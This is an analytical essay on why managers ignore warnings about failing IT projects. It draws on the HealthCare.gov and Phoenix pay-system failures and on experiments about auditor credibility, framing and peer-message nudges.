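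Past success made CMS officials optimistic. They were used to large projects going badly before launch, and had fixed the problems with Medicare Part D, a prescription drug programme, after it opened in 2006. One official recalled a sense that "it is always like this on major projects". This experience was a reasonable guide up to a point, but HealthCare.gov was larger and more complex than the Part D website. The Part D website had also opened three weeks late after several delays, so CMS had evidence that it could postpone a launch and recover.

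The HHS Office of Inspector General adds that bad news was so common that CMS leaders became desensitised to it. This explanation is based partly on interviews after the launch and is hard to test. The 18 formal warnings arrived less than once a month on average, so if officials did get used to bad news, it was probably through emails, meetings and weekly reports. The reported problems were real, but a manager who hears every week that a project is behind may find it difficult to tell when the situation has become much worse.

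Authority was unclear at CMS. When the investigators asked who had led the project, several staff named positions that nobody held, and between them they named four divisions. If several offices share responsibility for a warning, each can easily expect another to act on it. At PSPC, three people clearly had the authority, but nobody independent supervised them. They also left no record of deciding to launch, so no document shows how they weighed the warnings against the schedule.

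The Auditor General of Canada concludes that the executives did not understand how important the warnings were. That may be true of the project's general outlook, but it explains the briefing on 18 February less well. The executives had told deputy ministers about more than 100 defects three weeks earlier, so they evidently knew that the defects were worth mentioning. They may have thought the manual solutions had dealt with them, or they may not have wanted the Deputy Minister to intervene, but the published evidence doesn't show which.

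The managers had arguments for continuing. An HHS official said that people needed insurance and that, without major problems, it was important to move forward. This is a good reason to launch an imperfect website, but only if it has no major problems, which was the point in dispute. PSPC told the deputy ministers that it lacked the money and the pay advisers to keep the old system running, that a delay would mean asking for more funding, and that another chance to launch might be a long way off. These were real drawbacks to a delay, and the Auditor General did not estimate them. However, PSPC had helped create them by moving pay work to Miramichi before it knew whether the new system worked.

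CMS later agreed with the investigators' lessons and said it was developing a culture that "embraces bad news". PSPC agreed with the recommendations it received, and its representative told a parliamentary committee that the pay problems were "an unacceptable situation for which I am deeply sorry", according to a transcript on openparliament.ca.

### How the two failures compare

In both projects, several people independently reported serious problems months before the launch, and some had been hired or asked to do so. Managers also cut functions to keep to the schedule and went live without fully testing the system as a whole. These similarities make it hard to blame the outcome on one unconvincing messenger.

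The failures call for different remedies, though. Canada's Deputy Minister needed a source of information that the project's executives did not control. The CMS Administrator already had one in the technical adviser, but the adviser's reports did not change the project's course enough. CMS needed a leader with the authority and time to act on them.

The managers also learned in different ways that they were wrong. HealthCare.gov failed publicly within hours of its launch, and CMS quickly brought in new leaders and engineers. Phoenix kept running and paid many people correctly while errors accumulated. PSPC had finished its contingency plan less than two weeks before the launch, and all but one of the plan's scenarios kept Phoenix in operation while staff fixed the problems.

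## Does the messenger's credibility decide whether a warning is heard?

In the Dutch cases, managers may have ignored the warning because they doubted the auditor, or they may only have used those doubts as an excuse. An experiment can separate the two explanations by assigning the messenger's reputation at random, so that it doesn't depend on whether a participant wants to continue the project. Cuellar, Keil and Johnson did this in their 2006 experiment, and most of the evidence on credibility comes from work by the same group up to 2014.

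A messenger's credibility depends on how much expertise they seem to have and how reliably they seem to tell the truth. An auditor may be honest but know too little about a payments system, or understand it perfectly and still exaggerate. The Dutch IT director who asked "How could you know?" was questioning the messenger's expertise. A manager who has heard several false alarms is more likely to question the messenger's reliability.

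### From credibility to the decision

In *The Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting in Information Systems Projects*, participants played a decision maker who received bad news about a project from an auditor, and the researchers varied the auditor's credibility. Participants found the report more relevant when the auditor was more credible, and those who found it more relevant were more willing to discontinue the project.

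Relevance is in the middle of this chain because a manager can believe a warning and still not act on it. Some CMS officials, for example, knew that HealthCare.gov was in trouble but thought that large projects always look like that before launch. According to Cuellar, doubts about the messenger lead to a similar result because the manager sets the report aside early and never works out what would follow if it were true.

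The evidence for the second half of this chain is weaker, because the researchers measured relevance rather than varying it. A later Belgian experiment with accounting students also raises doubt about it. Its researchers measured perceived relevance and perceived risk but left both out of their model. They explain in *Does the Organization Power through Top Management Support help Internal Auditors* that they did not want to overcomplicate the model, and that their measurements confirmed that the two variables added nothing to its logic. The experiment was small and varied the auditor's relationship with the project owner, not credibility as such, so it doesn't refute the earlier finding. But it suggests that a messenger's reputation may affect the decision without changing how relevant the warning seems.

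It is also unclear what else made a report seem relevant in 2006. The journal article names the gender of the person reporting the bad news. *The Deaf Effect Response to Whistle-Blowing* (2006), a workshop paper with a nearly identical summary, instead names the message's salience (how strongly it stands out). The two papers probably describe the same experiment, analysed in different ways. If so, credibility is the only influence on relevance that is among the main findings of both analyses.

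Salience would fit Evans's theory of a quick first judgement of relevance. It would also fit the case of the CMS official who got a "first inkling" of trouble from a broken account system rather than from written reports.

A gender effect would be harder to defend as good judgement than a credibility effect. A manager who gives less weight to a doubtful source may be reasoning well, because a messenger's credibility is at least some guide to whether a warning is accurate. But the auditor's gender gives the manager no information about the state of the software. If gender changed how relevant participants found the same news, perceived relevance partly reflects prejudice.

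### Does it help if reporting is part of the job?

The next experiment, the one with 105 undergraduates, which Cuellar described in 2007, examined role prescription as well as credibility. In the scenario, management pressed the project leader to implement the system rather than hold it for further testing. This pressure gave participants a reason to ignore the report, as the launch dates did at CMS and in the Phoenix project, although the students would face no consequences for holding the system.

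If credibility and role prescription each had two versions, about 26 students read each of the four combinations. Cuellar also measured risk perception (how risky a participant thought the situation was) and risk propensity (the participant's general willingness to take risks).

He analysed the answers with partial least squares, a method that combines several questionnaire items into one score for each concept and then estimates the arrows between the concepts. Credibility, role prescription and risk perception all influenced how relevant the message seemed. Relevance, risk perception and risk propensity influenced the decision. Written in the same form as the simpler model, this gives:

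perceived relevance = *a*₁ × credibility + *a*₂ × role prescription + *a*₃ × perceived risk + error

decision to hold = *b*₁ × perceived relevance + *b*₂ × perceived risk − *b*₃ × risk propensity + error

Credibility affects the decision only through relevance here, so its effect is *a*₁ × *b*₁. Perceived risk affects the decision both directly and through relevance, so its total effect is *b*₂ + *a*₃ × *b*₁. With invented values of 0.30 for *b*₂, 0.40 for *a*₃ and 0.50 for *b*₁, the total is 0.30 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.50. A project leader who thinks the project is safe is therefore less inclined to hold the project and to see the auditor's report as relevant.

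Cuellar took the two risk variables from Sitkin and Weingart's 1995 model of risky decisions and added the decision maker's confidence in his or her own abilities as an influence on both. This may be the most worrying part of the model for an auditor, who can try to build a reputation for accuracy but can do little about a manager's confidence.

A warning might count for more when it comes from someone whose job is to give it, for several reasons. The organisation has in effect vouched for that person by appointing them. An auditor assigned to a project also has time to examine it and a right to ask for documents. Somebody who speaks up without being asked may have a grievance or a rival project, and the manager can't easily tell. A formal report also leaves a record, so ignoring it is riskier.

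But a manager could reasonably pay more attention to a programmer's warning than to an auditor's. Auditors, whose job is to look for faults, nearly always find some, so their warnings may come to seem routine. A programmer who goes outside the normal chain of command to say that a system is unsafe risks a good deal, as the dismissed auditors in Keil's interviews discovered, and presumably would not do it over something trivial.

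In *The Role of a Bad News Reporter in Information Technology Project Escalation*, Lee, Cuellar and colleagues (2014) found experimentally that people ignored bad news when it came from somebody who was not assigned to report it, or whom they did not find credible. An organisation that relies on volunteers to report problems should therefore expect managers to discount them, whether or not they deserve it.

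Lee and colleagues' experiment is probably the same as the one with 105 undergraduates. The research team overlaps, and both accounts use the concepts of credibility, role prescription, relevance and the two kinds of attitude to risk. The 2014 article also uses qualitative data from the experiment. Neither account confirms the match, but it is safer to count them as one piece of evidence than as an experiment and a successful replication.

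The two accounts differ on the role of perceived risk. In the 2007 version, perceived risk is one factor that makes a message seem relevant. In the 2014 version, the messenger influences the decision partly through perceived risk, because a warning from a credible or assigned reporter makes the project look riskier. Both are plausible and could be true at once. A manager who already thinks a project is risky will pay attention to an auditor, and an auditor who gets attention will make the project look riskier. Researchers who measure relevance and risk in the same session cannot easily tell which came first.

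### Men, women and risk

Lee and colleagues also found that men were more willing than women to take risks and less likely to perceive them, and concluded that this made men more likely to ignore a warning. Their finding is about the gender of the person who receives the warning, whereas the 2006 finding is about the gender of the person who gives it.

The researchers could randomly assign the reporter's credibility but not the participants' gender, so differences in experience or field of study between the male and female students could account for part of the result. The finding is also a group average, which does little to help an auditor predict how one particular manager will respond, especially since the auditor can find out directly how risky that manager thinks the project is.

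### Would people in other countries respond in the same way?

Cuellar planned to repeat the experiment in several countries. He had agreements with colleagues in the United States, Germany and South Africa, and was looking for two more countries. He intended to treat white and black South Africans as separate groups. He planned to describe each culture using measures from GLOBE, an international research project on culture and leadership. His predictions are below.

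| Cultural trait | Prediction | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional collectivism (individuals put the group first) | Role prescription counts for more | If the organisation has assigned someone to report, its members will trust that person |
| Uncertainty avoidance | Role prescription counts for more, and people take fewer risks | People like defined rules and want to avoid danger |
| Power distance (deference to those in authority) | The message seems less relevant, and the project continues | Management wants the system implemented |
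| Performance orientation | The message seems less relevant, and the project continues | People concentrate on meeting the project's goals |
| Future orientation | The message seems more relevant, and the project is less likely to continue | People concentrate on achieving good results |

The prediction about power distance depends heavily on the scenario. Participants who defer to authority are expected to implement the system because management is pressing for it. If senior managers had asked for caution, the same deference should have made participants more willing to listen to the warning. Power distance might therefore make an organisation follow its leaders more closely, whether they favour pressing ahead or caution, rather than make it ignore warnings in general.

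It would also have been difficult to separate the effects of the five traits. GLOBE's measures describe whole societies or organisations, so Cuellar planned to average the participants' answers within each of six groups and give everyone in a group the same cultural scores. An equation that predicts each group's average decision from five traits and a constant has six unknown numbers, so with six groups it would normally fit any results perfectly, even results that had nothing to do with culture.

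Cuellar, Keil and colleagues (2007) helped with this problem by narrowing the question to collectivism alone in *The Impact of Collectivism on the Deaf Effect in IT Projects*. They planned experiments in the United States, Germany, China, South Africa and Saudi Arabia. Countries still differ in many other ways, so a difference between American and Chinese students may not be due to collectivism.

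The paper presented this as research in progress and had no results. Cuellar later listed "cross-cultural" as a keyword of his dissertation, but his summary of its findings does not mention culture. The hypotheses are sensible, but the 2007 plans are not evidence that collectivism makes managers more or less likely to ignore bad news.

### Politics and the illusion of control

Cuellar's finished 2009 dissertation contains three laboratory experiments and a case study. Cuellar concludes that decision makers tend to see a warning as irrelevant when they think the reporter is not credible and the risk of failure is low. They then ignore or overrule the warning and continue the project.

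He adds that an illusion of control and a perception that the environment is highly politicised also make the deaf effect more common. An illusion of control is an exaggerated belief that one can steer the outcome. A project leader with this belief can accept everything in the auditor's report and still carry on, confident of fixing the problems in time. Arno Nuijten, one of the researchers behind the Dutch case study, later tested perceived control in his own experiments.

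Politics could affect credibility more directly. A manager who thinks that everyone in the organisation is manoeuvring for advantage may ask who benefits from an audit report before asking whether it is true. That is understandable where people do use audits against each other, but it is a poor way to judge the report, because a warning can serve somebody's interests and still be correct.

The politicised environment probably comes from the case study. In 2007, Cuellar wrote that researchers had hardly tested how the organisation around a decision maker affects the decision, and he proposed the case study partly to fill this gap. He planned to interview people who had made, influenced or tried to influence decisions to continue or change course. This improves on the studies by Keil and by Sarens and Nuijten, who heard only from auditors. Two researchers would code the transcripts and reconcile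 their results.

Cuellar's potential site was US-VISIT, a Department of Homeland Security project to track visitors entering and leaving the United States. He does not name the project he studied when he summarises the dissertation, so the findings about politics and control may not describe US-VISIT.

In the summary, Cuellar lists role prescription among the factors that increase the deaf effect. Taken literally, this means that managers are more likely to ignore people whose job is to report. Lee and colleagues state the opposite, which Cuellar also assumes in his own hypotheses. He most likely means that role prescription matters and that managers are more likely to ignore a messenger who lacks it.

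### What do the experiments show about a messenger's record?

These role-playing experiments do not directly test whether managers stop listening to an auditor who has been wrong before. Participants read a description of the reporter and make one decision, so they have no chance to see most of the reporter's warnings prove false before deciding how to respond to the next one.

A description of an auditor's reputation is much clearer than experience. It states the reputation as a fact, in a sentence or two, and everyone in the same group receives the same description. A manager has to infer the reputation from past projects, which can be ambiguous. If the team fixes a problem the auditor warned about and the project succeeds, the manager may remember the warning as a false alarm. Managers also forget, and they hear about the auditor from colleagues who have their own reasons to complain.

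The wording of the descriptions matters too. In the Belgian experiment, the hostile description of Mr Johnson mentions his history of exposing failings, adds that managers see him as a policeman, and ends by calling him an "OPPONENT WHO IS NOT TO BE TRUSTED". The friendly version calls him a "TRUSTED PARTNER".

In the hostile version, Mr Johnson has a bad reputation and participants read an instruction, in capital letters, about whether to trust him, but there is no mention of him having been wrong. If he has a long history of exposing failings, there were presumably failings to expose, and his record of accuracy may be excellent. A participant who discounts his warning might be responding to his motives, his unpopularity or the instruction itself. This is not a flaw in the experiment, because the researchers wanted to vary the relationship between the auditor and the project owner, but it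 means the result should not be treated as evidence about false alarms.

To study the effect of a messenger's track record properly, researchers would have to give participants a series of warnings with known outcomes and vary how often the warnings were false. They could then see how quickly trust falls, whether it recovers after a few accurate warnings, and whether people discount later warnings more than the record justifies. The credibility experiments cannot answer these questions, but they do show that a messenger's reputation can change how people respond to the same bad news. That finding is necessary but not enough to explain the effects of false alarms.

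### Students and single decisions

Cuellar's 105 participants, like the Belgian ones, were students, not managers. The Belgian researchers defend using students by citing Ashton and Kramer, who wrote in 1980 that real decision makers have "information-processing characteristics and biases that are extremely similar" to those of students. They add that researchers should first establish that a cause has an effect, then repeat the test with different people in different settings.

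Even so, students may give credibility more weight than managers would, or less. Students reading about an unfamiliar project can't check the auditor's claims, so they mostly have to rely on the scenario's description of the auditor. They may also guess that the researchers included the description because it was supposed to matter. A manager who knows the system can judge some of the claims directly, which should make the auditor's reputation less important. But a manager may have worked with the auditor for years, and a grudge from that time would probably influence the manager more than a sentence in a questionnaire influences a student.

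The experiments also stop at the first decision. The Dutch auditors came back with more evidence or went to the manager's superiors, but a participant who marks "continue" on a form doesn't have to deal with the auditor again. The experiments therefore explain the first response to a warning better than they explain why a company ignores several warnings over a year.

Auditors may also find these findings hard to apply. As the Belgian researchers point out, earlier studies concentrated on characteristics of the messenger, and of the messenger's relationship with the manager, that tend to be stable. An auditor who has just discovered that a project is failing cannot quickly build a better reputation, but asking someone the manager already trusts to examine the same evidence may make the warning more credible.

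A good reputation does not always ensure that a warning is heard. The Dutch auditors had undamaged reputations, and Nuijten and colleagues note that managers sometimes ignore warnings even from auditors whose role is to give them. In *Deaf Effect for Risk Warnings*, Nuijten (2012) therefore set out to explain why project owners ignore warnings from credible messengers.

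## Why are credible warnings ignored too, and what gets them heard?

In his dissertation, Nuijten tested three reasons why a project owner might ignore a credible auditor. The owner may feel in control of the project, may see the auditor as an opponent, or may react to how the auditor words the warning.

### Feeling in control

In *Psychologische valkuilen bij grote IT-projecten*, a Dutch article based on the dissertation, Nuijten and Commandeur (2016) compare a large project to a family's drive to a campsite in the south. After 900 kilometres in the heat, the passenger firmly tells the driver to stop at the next parking area and find somewhere to spend the night. The driver takes this as a reproach, speeds up and passes the parking area. On a software project, the driver is usually the project manager and the passenger the internal auditor.

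By this point the driver wants to finish the journey more than he wants a pleasant holiday. Nuijten and Commandeur think that project managers also come to put finishing ahead of the original goal. Once work begins, people tend to neglect the business case, which sets out why the organisation wanted the system, and watch the schedule, the budget and the percentage complete. A manager in this position may think a warning that the system won't deliver its benefits is irrelevant, even when it comes from an auditor he respects.

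Perceived control, the belief that one can influence how a situation turns out, makes this worse. According to the research that Nuijten and Commandeur review, people who feel more in control tend to see less risk, and those who see less risk take more of it. The psychologist Ellen Langer described the illusion of control in 1975. For example, someone who needs a six blows on the die and believes the chance of rolling one is higher than one in six.

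Several ordinary features of a large project encourage this feeling. The team describes the finished system in detail, and people tend to think an outcome they need is more likely when they can picture it clearly. Managers choose a proven method and read about progress in a familiar layout. Visible management controls can also make people feel safer and take more risks, so the reports and reviews an organisation adds to protect a project may have this effect on its owner.

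Organisations also like to give difficult projects to managers with a record of success. Nuijten and Commandeur argue that this record can hinder them, because experienced managers readily notice what confirms their earlier experience and are fairly insensitive to what departs from it. The CMS officials who compared HealthCare.gov to Medicare Part D seem to have reasoned this way.

However, experience can also give managers real control. A manager who has rescued three late projects may well know how to rescue a fourth, and a questionnaire that measures how much control people feel can't show whether they have it. An auditor could learn more by asking the manager what they would do if a particular test failed a week before the launch.

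### Gains and losses

The wording of a warning could matter because people treat gains and losses differently. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed in 1979 that people tend to play safe when thinking about possible gains and to take risks when thinking about possible losses.

Suppose a company hopes to earn €60 million from a new system. Redirecting the project would guarantee €20 million, while continuing would give a one-in-three chance of €60 million and a two-in-three chance of nothing. Both choices are worth €20 million on average. An auditor could describe redirection as securing €20 million or as giving up €40 million. Both descriptions refer to the same outcome, but the manager is more likely to continue after hearing the second, because continuing then looks like a chance to avoid a loss.

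An auditor who tries to frighten a manager with the size of the losses may therefore make the manager more determined to carry on. The sunk cost effect works similarly. Nuijten and Commandeur compare the manager to a gambler who keeps betting to win back earlier losses, with each bet adding to the amount that needs winning back.

### Partners and opponents in the laboratory

*Collaborative Partner or Opponent* (Nuijten, Keil and Commandeur, 2016) reports two experiments on how these influences combine. The term "partner" comes from stewardship theory, the 1997 theory behind the categories in the Dutch field study. "Opponent" comes from its rival, agency theory, which assumes that people have conflicting goals and need watching.

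Participants who saw the auditor as a partner found the warning more relevant, thought the project riskier and were less willing to continue it. The researchers tested their core model on both students and practitioners and found the same pattern in each group. This suggests that the pattern isn't limited to students, although the practitioners were also deciding about an imaginary project.

The partner had a smaller advantage when the researchers framed the outcomes as losses. To illustrate with invented numbers, a partner might lower the average willingness to continue from 5 to 3 on an eight-point scale when participants think about gains, but only from 6 to 5 when they think about losses. Perhaps people who badly want to avoid a loss will gamble no matter who advises against it. If so, a good relationship helps least on a project that has already wasted a lot of money, where the company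 most needs the manager to listen.

The result for perceived control is more encouraging. Whether the auditor was a partner or an opponent made more difference when participants felt strongly in control of the project. A worried manager may listen to any auditor, whereas a confident one has to be persuaded, so the auditor's relationship with the manager matters more. But a confident manager could still ignore a partner more often than a worried manager would, because the result concerns only the gap between the two kinds of auditor.

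Nuijten and Commandeur, summarising the research in their Dutch article, say that the three factors strengthen one another's effects. This is right if it means that partnership and talk of gains work better together than separately. But talk of losses narrowed the gap between opponent and partner, so it doesn't follow that an opponent who talks about losses is especially easy to ignore.

### The PENSION-VIEW experiments

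Verbraak-Kolevska (2018), in *Internal Audit Effectiveness*, a thesis at Erasmus University Rotterdam, looked for other ways to make managers listen. One chapter is the Belgian experiment on support from top management. Another, *Nudging with Descriptive Social Norms to Overcome the Deaf Effect*, tests whether it helps for auditors to tell managers what their colleagues do. Both use a scenario adapted from the 2016 experiments.

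The participant is a senior vice president at a large insurance company who has inherited PENSION-VIEW, a prestigious project to build a system that would show all citizens their complete pension information. Competitors have decided to wait for a standard software package, so the company could be first in the market and earn €60 million. If the system is late, or is unreliable in its first month, the company will gain nothing.

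The main risk is that PENSION-VIEW has to collect data from many other systems. Shortly before launch, Mr Johnson warns of serious weaknesses in how the team designed and ran its tests of these connections. In the peer-message experiment, participants marked their decision on an eight-point scale from "definitely redirect" to "definitely continue", then rated how strongly they agreed that they would certainly continue.

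Participants in this scenario inherited the project, so unlike many managers who ignore bad news, they had no earlier decision of their own to defend. This may have affected the results. The scenario also described the stakes as a possible gain of €60 million. The 2016 experiments found that partnership works better when people think about gains, so partners may have been more persuasive in PENSION-VIEW than they would be if the stakes were described as a possible loss.

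A few sentences describing the auditor's reputation as a partner rather than an opponent made students much less willing to continue the project. The coefficient for partnership, where negative values mean less deafness, was −0.414 among the 78 students in the experiment on top management support and −0.441 among the 103 students whose answers the researchers analysed in the peer-message experiment. When about half the participants read each description, switching from opponent to partner is a change of two standard deviations in the partnership variable. The larger coefficient therefore means that willingness to continue fell by almost 0.9 of a standard deviation, or about 1.3 points on a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.5.

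### Does it help if the board supports the auditor?

In the experiment on top management support, some students read that the executive board paid great attention to audit recommendations and followed up on them personally, while others read that the board ignored the recommendations. Strong support had no overall effect on the decision, although the researchers had expected it to make participants listen.

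Board support for the auditor changed how much the relationship mattered, with an interaction coefficient of 0.207. Participants were much more willing to listen to a partner than to an opponent when the board took no interest in audits, but the gap was smaller when the board supported the auditor. Strong support seems to have made the opponent more persuasive and, judging by the study's graph, the partner slightly less so.

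This makes sense for an opponent. A manager who dislikes the auditor may still comply if the board is going to check, as the auditor on the Dutch risk governance project believed. It is less obvious why support would harm a partner. *Does the Organization Power through Top Management Support help Internal Auditors* suggests that mentioning the board's follow-up may draw attention to the bad consequences of ignoring the auditor. Participants would then think about losses, which encourages risk-taking. Another possibility is that an adviser backed by a watchful board may no longer feel like a partner.

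The groups were small, so the harm to partners may be due to chance. The researchers say only that support "may be" counterproductive for a partner. This experiment is too weak a reason for an auditor to turn down the board's support, though mentioning that support at the start of a friendly conversation might be unwise.

### Telling managers what their colleagues do

Adding a sentence to a warning is easier than changing a relationship. The peer-message experiment tested a descriptive norm, a statement of what most people in the same position do. Such a statement is a kind of nudge, a small change in presentation that influences a decision without forcing it. In a field experiment, hotel guests were more likely to reuse their towels when a card said that most guests did so, and the most effective card referred to guests who had stayed in the same room.

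The experiment had four versions of the scenario. Mr Johnson was either a partner or an opponent, and he either just advised redirecting the project or added that most project owners in the company do so in these circumstances. When he added this, he also urged the participant to "JOIN YOUR FELLOW PEERS and REDIRECT the project LIKE YOUR PEERS DO".

The researchers recruited 171 undergraduates at two Belgian universities. They discarded 24 forms that were incomplete or gave several answers to the main question. They then removed 44 students who could not correctly recall whether the auditor had mentioned their peers, leaving 103.

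The peer message had a coefficient of −0.150, about a third the size of the partnership coefficient. The message clearly reduced willingness to continue when it came from a partner (−0.326, *p* = 0.019), but made no detectable difference when it came from an opponent (0.094, *p* = 0.525). The *p*-value is the probability of getting a result at least this large by chance if the message had no effect, and researchers conventionally look for a value below 0.05.

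Brown and Fanning found a similar pattern in a 2019 experiment on financial reporting rather than software. When an auditor did managers a favour, they agreed more with the auditor's advice if the auditor behaved like a coach, but less if the auditor behaved like a police officer. People may look for a motive when someone they distrust tries to persuade them, so that a favour or a remark about colleagues makes them more suspicious.

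There is reason to be cautious about the peer message. Its overall effect had a *p*-value of 0.036, and its interaction with partnership had one of 0.042, but both come from one-tailed tests, which count only results in the predicted direction. Two-tailed tests would roughly double these values, to about 0.07 and 0.08, above the usual 0.05 threshold. The researchers justify one-tailed tests by saying that their hypotheses predicted a direction, but they also warned that the message might backfire, which a two-tailed test allows for.

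Their own example of backfiring is a sign in Arizona's Petrified Forest National Park saying that many past visitors had taken petrified wood. The park wanted to discourage theft, but it rose by about 8%, apparently because visitors learned that it was common.

The other problem is that the researchers removed 44 students, 30% of those with usable answers, for failing a recall test. Removing students who overlooked the message gives a better idea of what happens when people pay attention. But the test came after the students had been randomly assigned to groups and had read the scenario, and those who found the message persuasive may have been more likely to remember it. If so, the exclusions made the message look more effective than it was.

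### The follow-up with managers

The researchers published a follow-up in 2024 with 88 American managers, recruited through the survey company Qualtrics. They averaged nearly 38 years of age and 7.4 years' experience with information-systems projects, so they were much closer to real project owners than the students were. They read the same four versions of the scenario. The follow-up also reports an experiment with 170 Belgian students, which the researchers present as a replication.

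This time the researchers proposed that the peer message works by changing the perceived social norm, or what participants believe most of their colleagues would do. They estimated one path from the message to this belief and another from the belief to the decision. Multiplying the two coefficients gives the effect of the message through perceived norms, which was −0.068 for managers (0.281 × −0.243) and −0.042 for students (0.219 × −0.194).

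Partnership also influenced perceived norms, perhaps because people see a partner as a member of their own group, and it affected the decision directly. In the table, the partnership figures for the 2024 analyses are the sum of both effects, while the peer-message figures for 2024 include only the effect through perceived norms.

| Participants | Partner instead of opponent | Peer message |
|---|---|---|
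| 78 Belgian accounting students | −0.41 | Not tested |
| 103 Belgian students who passed the recall test | −0.44 | −0.15 |
| 88 American managers | −0.31 | −0.07 |
| 170 Belgian students | −0.36 | −0.04 |

The partnership effect is reasonably consistent among both experienced managers and students. The peer message has a very small effect in the later analyses. For the managers, −0.068 is about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, again assuming a standard deviation of 1.5. The message might still be worth including because it takes little effort to add, but it probably wouldn't change the mind of a manager determined to launch.

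Even this small effect is hard to interpret. One of the four statements that measured perceived norms repeats Mr Johnson's claim about colleagues almost word for word, so agreement with it partly shows that participants had read and remembered his message. It is also unclear whether the belief led to the decision, as it was for perceived relevance in the earlier experiments, because someone who already wants to redirect a project may assume that most sensible colleagues would do the same.

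The follow-up also leaves out the earlier hypothesis that partnership changes how well the message works. The claim that the peer message helps only when it comes from a partner is therefore based mainly on the 103 students, with some support from interviews.

### Are the two groups of Belgian students the same people?

The 171 students in the thesis and the 170 in the follow-up are almost certainly the same people. Both groups were undergraduates taking accounting and information-systems courses at two Belgian universities. In both, 63% were men, 75% were European, and average work experience was 1.5 years. The average age was 23 in the thesis and 23.6 in the follow-up. Both groups read the same scenario and the same four descriptions of Mr Johnson.

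A change in the analysis could explain why so many more students had usable answers. The thesis combined two questions about continuing and rejected students who gave more than one answer to the main one. The follow-up used only the question about whether they would certainly continue, so it could include students who answered that question properly but gave more than one answer to the other. It also doesn't report excluding anyone for failing to recall the message.

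The list of questions in the thesis, however, leaves out the four statements about perceived norms, which the follow-up describes as developed for that study. The students may have answered them in the original session without the thesis reporting it. If they didn't, the two studies must have used different groups with remarkably similar characteristics.

If the students are the same, only the managers' experiment counts as an independent replication. The student analysis is still useful because it shows what happens when the researchers keep nearly everyone and measure the outcome differently. The model explained 42% of the variation in the decision in the thesis and 26% in the follow-up. The two models contain different variables, but the drop suggests that the choice of whom to include made a considerable difference.

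### What do chief audit executives think?

The researchers also interviewed ten chief audit executives, the heads of internal audit departments, about using peer messages in practice. All worked for large organisations in the Netherlands or Belgium, including banks, hospitals, an energy company and a railway. Nine thought that a descriptive norm could influence managers, and eight had used one. One said, "I always use examples about how others do things within the organization", and added that this worked in most situations.

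The tenth thought that about 90% of computing projects fail and that auditors should accept this instead of nudging. He added that boards often set no norm for an auditor to appeal to. His figure is far higher than the estimates in the research on escalation, but his point about norms is good. An auditor can't truthfully tell a manager that most colleagues redirect troubled projects if most of them press on.

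This limits the technique more than the experiments suggest, because in the scenario Mr Johnson states that most project owners redirect. In a company where managers usually ignore auditors, a truthful message would be that most project owners carry on, which could encourage the manager to do the same, as the sign did in the park. Peer messages are therefore easiest to use in companies where managers already listen to auditors.

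The interviewees had seen or could imagine other ways a peer message could backfire. All ten mentioned the organisation's culture, and many said that managers competing for promotion may want to do the opposite of their colleagues. One compared this to a mountain stage of the Tour de France, where a cyclist may be more determined to reach the top after hearing that a rival has given up. Two worked in organisations where projects were run so badly that nobody would want to imitate the other managers. Nine mentioned the auditor's relationship with the manager, and one warned that comparisons with better-behaved colleagues may backfire when they come from a "policeman".

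None of the interviewees thought peer messages were unethical, though most attached conditions. Six said the message must be true, and four said it must not become a trick. Two worried about the auditor's long-term credibility. Three saw nudging as part of normal communication, since managers try to influence auditors too. The most sceptical interviewee saw no ethical problem in the nudge itself, but thought it could make it less clear who is responsible for finding a solution.

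These opinions are useful for identifying where the technique might fail, but they are weak evidence that it works. The interviewees came from one researcher's professional network, and the question they were asked mentioned that the technique had worked in the experiments. They also know only their own side of the conversation, so an auditor who cites other managers and gets agreement can't tell whether the manager would have agreed anyway.

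### Is it the relationship, or being told not to trust him?

The most important finding in these experiments is that people listen more to an auditor described as a partner than to one described as an opponent. But the descriptions change more than the auditor's relationship with the manager. The opponent "does not add any value", which casts doubt on his expertise, and is "NOT TO BE TRUSTED", which casts doubt on his reliability. Nuijten set out to explain why managers ignore credible auditors, but the PENSION-VIEW experiments compare a credible auditor with one whose description undermines his credibility.

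The instruction in capital letters may also have told participants how to answer, but the experiment on top management support offers some evidence against this. It also used capital letters to describe the auditor's power, as either "VERY STRONG" or "VERY LOW". Participants rated his power 5.55 out of 7 on average when it was described as strong and 2.61 when it was described as low. A student who wanted to please the researchers could have guessed that a powerful auditor should get more attention. Yet the auditor's power had no overall effect on the decision, so participants were not following every hint.

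Participants didn't fully accept the description of the auditor, Mr Johnson, as an opponent, either. Those who read it gave an average of 3.86 out of 7 when asked how far they considered him a trusted partner, which is close to the middle of the scale. Those who read the friendly description gave 5.40. If the first group had taken literally the instruction not to trust him, their average should have been much lower. Perhaps they noticed that the description reports how other managers treat him, and that his findings about the tests were quite specific.

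This makes it less likely that the whole result comes from participants doing as they were told, but it doesn't separate the effect of the relationship from the effect of credibility. The two are probably hard to separate in real companies as well, since a manager who believes an auditor wants to embarrass him will also wonder whether the auditor exaggerates. The Dutch managers who treated auditors as opponents often also disputed the auditors' knowledge.

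A better experiment would vary the auditor's friendliness and track record independently. Each participant would read about an auditor who is either friendly or unfriendly (someone who likes exposing failures), and whose past findings have been either nearly always correct or often wrong. If participants ignored the accurate but unfriendly auditor more than the accurate and friendly one, the relationship would matter in its own right. Until someone runs this test, the safest conclusion is that managers listen more to an auditor who seems both helpful and trustworthy, though how much each quality contributes is unknown.

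### Can a partner still be independent?

Even if partnership makes managers listen, it might also make the auditor worse at the job. An auditor who wants a project to succeed may put off an unpleasant report, soften its wording or look less hard for reasons to stop the project. Managers would then ignore fewer warnings partly because they received fewer.

The experiments can't detect this drawback because Mr Johnson finds the same weaknesses and makes the same recommendation in every version. A real auditor's relationship with the project team could affect what the auditor finds. A friendly auditor may be reluctant to see problems, but staff may tell a friendly auditor about problems they would hide from one they saw as a policeman.

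Supporters of partnership can reply that the auditor is supposed to share the organisation's goals, which sometimes differ from the project owner's. Mr Johnson, the friendly auditor, helps teams "identify and manage project risks", but he still reports the weaknesses in PENSION-VIEW when the owner is under pressure to launch. Auditors already work as both inspectors and consultants.

This reply is convincing as long as the project and the organisation need the same thing, but it is weaker when the project should end. Mr Johnson asks only that the project be redirected, which a project owner can accept as help. The PENSION-VIEW experiments did not test how people respond when a partner recommends cancelling the project. The Dutch auditors who had joined in a project's daily work found that managers felt betrayed when the auditors later questioned whether it should continue.

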